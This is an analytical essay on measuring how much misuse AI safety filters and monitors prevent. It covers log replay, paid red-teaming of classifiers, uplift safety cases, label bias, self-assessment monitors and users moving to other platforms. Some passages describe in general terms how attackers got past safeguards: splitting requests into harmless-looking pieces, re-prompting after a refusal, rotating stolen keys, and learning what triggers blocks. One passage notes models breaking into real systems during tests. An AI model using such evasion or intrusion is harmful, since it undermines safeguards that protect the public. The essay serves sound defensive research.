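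Replaying requests that involve tools needs extra care, because a replayed cyberattack must not reach a real server. In a separate test on about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions, Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then compared real and simulated sessions, and mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these resources, it did so 11.6% of the time.

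### Which conversations can a provider replay?

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. This limit matters less for blocked requests, because the provider knows which ones they are and can replay them all. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic filter that flagged 0.05% of traffic, or about 1 in 2,000 requests. Finding misuse that passes the filter is as hard as before and still requires an audit sample.

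The 0.05% figure comes from a *shadow deployment*, in which a filter scores live traffic without blocking anything. Anthropic ran one on Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. If no other filter is blocking responses, a shadow run records both what the filter would have blocked and how the whole conversation went unblocked, including the user's follow-up questions. This is more informative than a replay of one response, but users receive the answers, so it raises the same ethical problem as withholding the filter. Cunningham and colleagues used the Anthropic run to measure refusals and computing costs, and did not report how much misuse the filter would have prevented.

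Privacy rules also limit which conversations are available. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, the API and conversations with attached files. These exclusions probably matter little for calculator hacking, which most users do nothing to cause. But someone planning a cyberattack has good reason to opt out of data sharing or use a temporary chat, so intent (U) affects who appears in the sample. If the people a filter is meant to stop are missing from the sample, the filter could look less useful than it is.

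Outside auditors can't replay private logs, but they may be able to use public ones. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. But WildChat's users had agreed to have their chats published, so serious misuse is unlikely to appear there.

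### Prompts chosen because they once caused failures

The 54% result is a reason for caution about flagged logs. The selected prompts came from real users, as the simulation's did, but OpenAI had picked them for their outcomes, much as a monitor picks conversations for a flagged log.

Prompts picked this way show whether a new model repeats the old one's mistakes, but not how often it makes mistakes. In one of the 20 categories, help with non-violent crime, failures on the selected prompts fell from 7.7% to zero between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In real traffic, the rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies.

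Still, 13 comparisons are too few to prove that selected prompts are useless. Three of the six misses were for extremism, where neither the old model nor the new one failed on any of the prompts, so the method predicted no change. Without those three, the method was right in 7 of 10 cases.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a more extreme case, a test that uses attack prompts designed to get past earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 97.3%. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because the prompts targeted Astra's predecessors, though Astra may well be much harder to get past. OpenAI says the older models' low scores are expected and do not represent real traffic.

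The same thing can happen when a provider compares two filters. Suppose an old filter and a new one each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent. The new filter catches 90% of the attacks that got past the old one and 90% of the attacks that the old one blocked. The old filter scores zero on the first set and 100% on the second. The filters are equally good, but either one can appear better depending on which log the provider uses for the test.

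### Testers who are paid to attack

Serious attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so companies also stage them through red-teaming. They recruit people with relevant skills and pay those who get past the safeguards. Everyone in the test is trying to obtain forbidden help, so their intent is known. For the same reason, the results can't show how common misuse is, though they do show how much effort it takes.

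Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example. Anthropic trains these filters on artificial examples based on written rules about what is allowed. The first version, published in 2025, held up well in testing, but it refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs. Later testing revealed weaknesses, and Anthropic developed several replacements.

In each round of testing, participants looked for a single method that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A grader compared each answer with an unfiltered baseline, the answer from a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues call a method a high-risk vulnerability if its answers to more than five of the questions have at least half as much detail as the baseline answers.

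| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| First replacement | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The trend is encouraging, but the last row is based on one discovery. At the earlier design's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The difference between the production version and the two before it could easily be luck. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between rounds. The rate also depends on how testers work, because someone who sends twice as many messages before succeeding halves the rate even if the filter is no better.

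The effort testers needed is more informative than the number of vulnerabilities they found. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. No method got answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives, but one may still exist. The paid testers found none for the two-stage version either, but outside experts later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

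Testers can also have advantages that attackers lack. For GPT-6 Astra, much of OpenAI's internal testing used the model's private reasoning and the confidential safeguard policies, and outside testers could see which layer of the system had blocked them. This access makes weaknesses easier to find, so testers should need less time than equally skilled attackers without it. OpenAI reports that one part of its automated testing used an estimated 200,000 hours of graphics-chip time. That figure indicates how thorough the search was, but it can't show how many people will attempt an attack.

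### From testers' hours to attacks prevented

To learn how much misuse a filter prevents, a provider has to connect the effort an attack takes with the effort attackers are willing to make. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Theirs is for a hypothetical company and concerns novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

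First, experts write a set of requests that someone following a particular route to large-scale harm would need to make. Testers try to get these requests answered, and the company records how many each tester has got answered after each hour of work. During the main test, the company tells testers when they would have been banned, but lets them continue and adds the time it would take to get another account to their total. It estimates that time in a separate test.

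Clymer and colleagues then put the results into an *uplift model*, which estimates how much harm the AI system adds. Expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The AI system changes only p(t). There are three versions of it: p_none without the system, p_pre with the system but no safeguards, and p_post with safeguards. The testers' results link the last two:

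p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

An attacker with unrestricted access makes Q requests per day, so r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, the attacker also spends E(r) days evading them, and then has the same chance of success as without them.

In an invented example, people make 100 attempts a year. Each attempt needs answers to 60 requests, at two per day, and then has a 10% chance of success. Tests show that evading the safeguards for 60 requests takes 45 days.

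| | Days needed | Attackers who persist that long | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 150 | 2% | 0.2 |
| AI system without safeguards | 30 | 40% | 4 |
| AI system with safeguards | 75 | 10% | 1 |

The safeguards prevent three successful attacks a year, which is the difference between the second and third rows. The uplift is 0.8 because Clymer and colleagues instead compare the protected system with no system, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to release a model.

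Now suppose that 30% of attackers, rather than 10%, would persist for 75 days. The safeguards would then prevent one attack instead of three, even though every test result is the same.

### The numbers that neither logs nor testers supply

The share of attackers who persist is one of several inputs that a flagged log can't provide. The log shows when a user stops sending requests, but not whether that person gave up, went to another company or learned to avoid being flagged. It also can't provide the total number of attempts, because it contains only those that a monitor flagged. The damage a successful attack causes and the chance of success without the AI system depend on events outside the provider's records. Clymer and colleagues would get these figures by surveying experts. To estimate how the unprotected system changes the chance of success, the experts would also use tests of what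 the model can do.

Testers can't replace the missing attackers either. A tester who stops after 20 hours has run out of paid time or interest, so we learn little about how long someone with a grievance and six months to spare would persist. Clymer and colleagues try to make testers at least as capable and motivated as real novices. They suggest paying a bonus for success, dropping contractors who perform poorly, and excluding anyone who owns shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer not to delay a release. If this works, testers will need less time than real novices, and the estimated risk will be too high rather than too low.

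The model also assumes that attempts are independent, which fails if someone publishes a working method. Others could then use a method that took one person 30 hours to find. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that companies can compensate with cautious estimates and continued testing. After release, testers would keep searching for methods, including on social media and black markets. If the estimated risk was heading above the limit, the company would have a month to respond. In an example simulation where the safeguards suddenly stopped working, the risk took three months to reach the limit. This approach wouldn't help with harms that take an attacker only a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem.

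They respond to the charge of guesswork by arguing that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than no model. They add that companies should treat results with caution when they depend heavily on the details, but that too much caution could raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly. Britain's AI Security Institute, which took part in the work, likewise presents it in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as one possible path among several.

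This is a reasonable defence of using the model to judge whether a system is safe enough to release. A company that decides without a model is still guessing how many attackers will give up, but less openly. The model also shows which guesses matter. In the example, research on how long attackers persist would be worth more than another thousand hours of testing.

The defence is weaker if the aim is to measure what the filter achieves, because deliberately overestimating risk can also overstate the filter's benefit. Suppose the company is unsure how many attempts there are and assumes 200 a year to be safe, when the true number is 100. The estimated number of attacks that succeed despite the safeguards doubles from one to two, but the estimated number that the safeguards prevent also doubles, from three to six.

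## Where the views part: how misuse is measured and whether users adapt

Adjustment, bounds, experiments and replay all need somebody to decide which conversations ended in misuse, but they treat the user's reaction to a block differently. A replay holds the user's words fixed, an experiment lets users react but only within the trial, and an adjustment formula usually leaves reactions out. Much of the disagreement between the four views comes from how misuse is labeled and how users react. An analyst who trusts the labels and expects blocked users to give up will accept evidence that an analyst who doubts either assumption will not.

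### When a relative of the filter grades the filter

Suppose a provider uses the filter's own scores to measure misuse, counting a case whenever a conversation scores at least t and the user still gets an answer. If an enforcing filter refuses every such request, the count will be zero whether the filter misses nine attacks in ten or none.

A label from a similar model has a milder form of this problem. In the two-arm example, 3,000 attempts succeed with the filter off and 1,000 with it on. Suppose 2,000 of those 3,000 come from plainly worded requests and 1,000 from disguised ones, and the filter stops all the plain requests and none of the disguised ones.

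| Who labels the outcome | Counted, filter off | Counted, filter on | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect reviewer | 3,000 | 1,000 | 67% |
| An unrelated reviewer who recognises half of each kind | 1,500 | 500 | 67% |
| A related model that recognises 95% of plain and 20% of disguised misuse | 2,100 | 200 | 90% |
| The filter itself | 2,000 | 0 | 100% |

The unrelated reviewer misses more misuse than the related model when the filter is off, but it estimates the filter's effect correctly because its errors are independent of the filter's.

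The related model can also make the worse filter look better. Suppose the old filter lets through 1,000 cases and a new one lets through 700, of which 200 are plain and 500 disguised. The related model gives a count of 290 for the new filter and 200 for the old one, so a provider relying on it would keep the old filter.

A causal graph of this problem has to separate what happened from what the reviewer recorded. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, draw such a graph for decisions that people make with the help of algorithms, with one variable for the true outcome and another for its recorded stand-in. For the filter, let Y be true misuse, V the reviewer's verdict, and E the shared error, meaning whatever hides a request from both the filter and the reviewer. The new part of the graph is

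F → B → Y → V, with E → R → B and E → V.

If a coin toss sets F, F and E are unrelated across all conversations but become related among those that end in misuse, because B is a collider on the path F → B ← R ← E and Y is a descendant of B. An enforcing filter removes plain misuse and leaves disguised misuse, so the related model recognises 70% of misuse with the filter off and 20% with it on, even though no arrow runs from F to V. The standard correction for label errors would need a separate recognition rate for each arm.

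Guerdan and colleagues also allow the decision to affect the recorded outcome directly. A treatment programme can raise a patient's medical costs while improving their health, so using cost to measure need would make the patient appear to have got worse. Here, that direct effect is an arrow from B to V. A reviewer who sees a refusal notice may read the rest of the transcript more suspiciously, or may assume that the user got nothing. Providers can reduce this effect by removing such notices before review, though the weaker model's style may still reveal that the filter acted.

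### Anthropic's self-assessment monitor

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which Claude reviews its own conversations. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude's output then records whether the user made a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation. The increase is under 2%, and users never see the assessment, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

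On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

The 78% measures agreement with another model, not the share of misuse found. Suppose there are 1,000 real cases and the stronger classifier flags 600 of them. Self-assessment then flags 468 of those 600. The comparison excludes the other 400, so self-assessment could find anywhere from 47% of all misuse, if it misses all 400, to 87%, if it catches them all.

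We have reason to expect the two models to miss the same things. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained the self-assessor on examples written by Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, and rewarded it partly for matching that model's priority scores. The self-assessor will therefore tend to miss what Mythos Preview misses. The filter is also related to the model, because its first stage is a probe that, as Anthropic explains, reuses computations already available in the model's network. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls self-assessment circular, because a prompt that got the model to help might also lead it to classify the conversation as harmless.

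But *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that language models often answer questions that they themselves flag as harmful, so a model that complies with an attack may still flag it. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separately trained classifiers pick up complementary signals, and that using both can be more robust than using either alone.

Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. 凤凰网 mentions more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, all from one API customer. These findings are the best evidence that self-assessment and the earlier tools do not share all their errors, but they provide no estimate of the misuse that both still miss.

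The discovery also shows how much the count of recorded misuse depends on how misuse is detected. One customer can add 100,000 cases to the record even if users' behavior hasn't changed. Fable 5 and its filters arrived in the same month as the new monitor, so comparing recorded misuse before and after June would mix the effect of the filters with the effect of better detection.

An analyst also cannot count the monitor's flags as misuse. If 1,000 conversations in a million are harmful, only about 7% of its flags would be correct at the reported rates. Some of the correct flags would be for requests that the model refused, though the monitor also records refusals, which helps separate them from misuse.

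### Labels that come from somewhere else

One remedy is to test detection on conversations that someone else has labelled harmful or harmless. For Anthropic's nuclear weapons classifier, the US National Nuclear Security Administration listed warning signs after a year of red-teaming. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of harmful queries in tests and flagged no harmless ones. Because the standard came from outside the company, the 5.2% it missed is more informative than disagreement between two Claude models. However, Anthropic ran the test on synthetic conversations, and real attackers may disguise their requests in ways those conversations didn't include.

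Another check is to change the labeller. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark (2026)*, Google's Gemma 4 wrote most of the test material and was also used as a monitor, so the researchers repeated their three main set-ups with eight other models to see whether this affected the results. A provider could have models from several developers label the same audit sample, with the filter's scores hidden, and estimate the filter's effect from each set of labels. If the filter looks much less effective when an unrelated model does the labelling, the original labeller probably shared the filter's blind spots. Similar estimates would be weaker evidence that it didn't, since models trained on much the same text could all make the same mistake.

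A third kind of evidence comes from people who encounter the harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude. Two of the investigations began with outside tips, one from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, and the other from OpenAI, which had seen a banned actor return to its own platform.

Outside reports also have a selection problem. A fraud victim rarely knows which model wrote the messages, and a planned biological attack may have no victims until it is carried out. Investigators also prefer striking cases. Anthropic says that its examples are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. A change in the number of reports could easily reflect a change in the investigators' interests.

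Outside reports can still test the monitors, because they don't come from the filter. Suppose monitors find 80 operations, outsiders report 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The monitors caught half of the outsiders' cases, so if they catch half of all operations, the total is 160. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an operation more likely to be on the other. If clumsy operations are easy for everyone to spot, the true total is above 160.

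Even inside a company, a second search can find incidents that the first one missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers models that broke into real systems during tests, not misuse by users. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff noticed the missed transcripts while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

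To settle whether labels are independent enough, a provider would need unrelated reviewers to read a random sample of conversations from each arm, including many that the usual monitor had cleared. The reviewers would not see the filter's verdict. The answer would hold only for that filter and monitor, because retraining either can change which errors they share.

### What blocked users do next

Anthropic's threat report covers December 2025 to August 2026. Its investigators found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models, and the only misuse of those models in the report is one case of distillation. The other actors used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are less heavily guarded. Anthropic notes that its safeguards greatly reduce the stronger models' ability to do harmful cyber work. The filters may have stopped the misuse, attackers may have chosen other Anthropic models, or their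 activity on Fable may have gone unnoticed. Fable was also available to the public for only about two of the nine months.

The cases in the report show that some users adapt. Claude refused nine in ten of one Iranian actor's openly malicious requests, but the actor then had more success by dividing the work into small, harmless-looking pieces across later sessions. A Chinese police academy student got past a refusal by prompting again and obtained guidance on controlling ten private citizens. An actor in Bangladesh ran a fake-news operation through 29 accounts, and Anthropic expects that actor to open more.

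Such behaviour complicates any design that treats an account as a person. If a trial left 1% of accounts unfiltered at random, someone with 29 accounts would have a 25% chance of holding at least one of them. Stolen access is a worse problem, because account age, contract and past conduct then describe the victim of the theft, and adjusting for them does not control for the thief's intent. A hacktivist attacked European political parties for a month using only API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and rotated the keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners'.

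Others could continue without the provider. A consultant used Claude to build a mass-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The consultant had designed it to run on local models, so banning the account ended development work on Claude but left the system running. A weapons cell in Yemen had already built simulation tools that did not need Claude.

These examples show that some users adapt, but not how common adaptation is. Threat reports cover people who persisted, not those who gave up after one refusal or stayed away because they had heard about the filter. The filter may therefore deter many people without leaving any record.

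Attackers can also learn from being blocked. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic found that using self-assessment to block attacks in real time lowered their success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see what triggered a block and try something else. Anthropic therefore runs the self-assessment where users can't see it and groups the flags by organisation each night. Anthropic had already acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards may become more or less effective as attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

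### When one user's block affects another user

Most causal methods assume that a person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment. *Causal Inference for Sequential Settings under Interference and Latent Confounding* (Paschalidis, Daskalakis and Shah, 2026) uses vaccination to show how this assumption can fail, because your risk of infection also depends on whether the people around you are vaccinated. Statisticians call this *interference*.

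Suppose a trial assigns accounts at random, with 500 people in each arm who want forbidden help. If neither arm affected the other, 300 would succeed in the unfiltered arm and 100 in the filtered one. But 50 of the blocked people buy access to unfiltered accounts and succeed there. The log then shows 350 cases in the unfiltered arm and 100 in the filtered one, so the filter appears to prevent 250 cases. If the filter covered everyone, nobody could sell unfiltered access, and the filter would prevent 200 cases per 500 such people.

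A published bypass causes a similar error. When the filter covers only a few accounts, hardly anyone has a reason to look for a way around it. When it covers everyone, many people look, and the first to succeed may tell the rest. If that raised the number of filtered successes from 100 to 180, the benefit of universal coverage would be 120, which a small trial would not have predicted. Deterrence causes an error in the other direction because it keeps people away from both arms of the trial, making the arms look more alike.

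Randomising by conversation or account does not remove any of these effects. The quantity of interest compares a world in which the filter covers everyone with one in which it covers no one, as M(F = 1) − M(F = 0) does. Paschalidis and colleagues can estimate such a contrast from the history of a single population, but their method needs a known map of who influences whom, and nobody knows who passes bypasses to whom. The method also assumes that nobody assigns treatments in response to earlier outcomes. A provider could meet this condition for F by switching the filter on at fixed times, but not for blocks, which depend on what users write after earlier successes and failures.

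A test of deterrence would require assigning whole countries to have the filter or not. This could limit interference among ordinary users, but criminals who trade API keys across borders are much harder to separate.

### When past blocks change later prompts

Even a single user creates a problem over time. A block on the first request (B₁) changes how the user writes the second. The second request's score (R₂) determines whether the filter blocks again (B₂), and hidden intent (U) affects both the score and the outcome:

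B₁ → R₂ → B₂ → Y, with U → R₂ and U → Y.

An analyst must hold R₂ fixed to estimate the effect of the second block, because R₂ links B₂ to intent. But the first block also affects R₂, so holding R₂ fixed removes part of the first block's effect. It also opens the path B₁ → R₂ ← U → Y, because R₂ is a collider on that path.

In an invented example, a coin toss decides whether the filter blocks the first request in each of 2,000 conversations. All first requests have the same score. Each arm contains 200 determined users and 800 harmless ones. If the first request passes, 160 of the determined users write a plain, high-scoring second request. If the filter blocks it, only 40 do, and the others disguise theirs. When the second request passes, plain requests from determined users succeed half the time and disguised ones a quarter of the time. Forty harmless users in each arm also get high scores.

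| First request | High-scoring second requests | Misuse if they pass | Low-scoring second requests | Misuse if they pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 200 | 40% | 800 | 1.25% |
| Blocked | 80 | 25% | 920 | 4.35% |

Suppose the filter then blocks a random 80% of the high-scoring second requests and 20% of the low-scoring ones. The analyst wants to know how the first block affects misuse on the second request if no second block follows. (Any misuse that the first block prevented directly would be a separate gain.)

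| Method | First request passed | First request blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Compare conversations whose second request passed | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Adjust for the second score in the usual way | 6.7% | 7.2% |
| Use the g-formula | 9% | 6% |

The correct answer is a fall from 9% to 6%, but both of the other methods show a rise. The crude comparison is wrong because the second block removed most of the plain requests. The usual adjustment is wrong because it gives both arms the same mix of high and low scores, when the first block's effect was to change that mix.

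The epidemiologist James Robins published the g-formula in 1986 for treatments that continue over time, where a patient's condition both responds to past treatment and guides the next one. For two requests it is

P(y | do(b₁, b₂)) = Σ P(y | r₁, b₁, r₂, b₂) P(r₂ | r₁, b₁) P(r₁),

summed over both scores. The important term is P(r₂ | r₁, b₁), which lets the second score follow from the first block instead of holding it at its overall average. In the example, this gives 0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 1.25% = 9% without the first block, and 0.08 × 25% + 0.92 × 4.35% = 6% with it.

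The formula can also evaluate a rule, such as refusing every high-scoring second request, as a filter with a fixed threshold would. Under this rule, only low-scoring second requests can end in misuse. Blocking the first request then *raises* misuse on the second from 1% to 4%, because determined users learn from the block to disguise what they want. The same block can therefore help or harm depending on what the filter does afterwards, so we can't give its effect a single value without specifying the rest of the policy.

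The g-formula requires three things of the data at every step:

- Given the recorded history, blocks must be unrelated to intent. This holds if they depend only on recorded scores and chance.
- Overlap must hold for every history, so a fixed threshold again prevents the analyst from learning what would happen without blocks.
- The history must be complete, with every request from the same person in order, including those that passed unflagged.

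A flagged log most clearly fails the third requirement, because it contains the first, blocked request but may lack the disguised one that followed. The analyst then can't estimate P(r₂ | r₁, b₁). Someone who returns under another name looks like two people, one who gave up and one who just arrived. The g-formula also assumes accurate labels and no interference between users. A provider that only wants to know the effect of the first block under its current rule can avoid most of these problems by randomising that block and comparing the two groups afterwards, but it still has to follow people across accounts.

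### Less misuse on one service

Users who leave a service can continue their misuse elsewhere. The best-measured examples come from social media bans. *The Great Ban (2024)* examines Reddit's removal of about 2,000 communities, after which 15.6% of the affected users left the site. Those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average, though about 5% of all users became much more toxic. Reddit improved partly because some of its most toxic users left, and according to the study, their toxic behavior may have moved to other sites.

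Users' behavior after they move to another platform varies. In *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming (2023)*, researchers followed two banned communities from Reddit to Voat, a similar site with less moderation. Toxicity was generally much higher in the new communities and rose strongly among conspiracy followers who left Reddit altogether. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation? (2020)* found that members of two other banned communities posted more per person after moving. Researchers could follow only users who kept their usernames, and tracing people between AI providers has the same problem.

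Displacement can be brief. Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment, lost its internet services in August 2022. *No Easy Way Out (2023)* describes users moving rapidly to the messaging service Telegram, then quickly returning once the forum was back. A rival forum gained little. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities (2025)* points out that earlier work mostly neglected the people already on the destination platform, whose communities may change when newcomers arrive.

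The analogy with AI is loose because a banned community has to rebuild its audience, whereas someone who wants an exploit needs only a model that will write one. Moving should therefore be easier for a blocked AI user, and the outcome depends more on what other models will help with. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) tested models on 1,849 cyber misuse prompts. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately, gave forbidden help on 44% of them. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

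These figures give a rough estimate of the net reduction, assuming each case involves a different person. In the two-arm example, the filter prevents 2,000 cases on the provider's own service. If 40% of those people turn to the open model and it helps 44% of them, 352 cases reappear elsewhere and the net reduction is 1,648. If all 2,000 turn to it, 880 cases reappear and the net reduction is 1,120. But people can try more than once. If all 2,000 made two independent attempts, 69% would succeed and the net reduction would fall to about 630.

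Counting cases may also make displacement look worse than it is. If users switch to an open model that writes a less effective exploit, the harm falls even when the number of successes doesn't. This matters most for the strongest models, whose filters block help that users can't easily find elsewhere. When any downloadable model can give the same help, a filter may reduce the misuse recorded at one company but change little else.

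No provider can measure total misuse across all models from its own logs, even if they are complete. Companies could share information about actors who move between them, as OpenAI did when it told Anthropic about the operation in Kenya, but they can't see how someone uses a model running on a private computer. Counts of attacks from victims, insurers and incident investigators would include misuse of every model, but also attacks that didn't use AI. Attackers also often strike in countries other than their own, so even introducing a filter country by country might produce no clear pattern in these counts.
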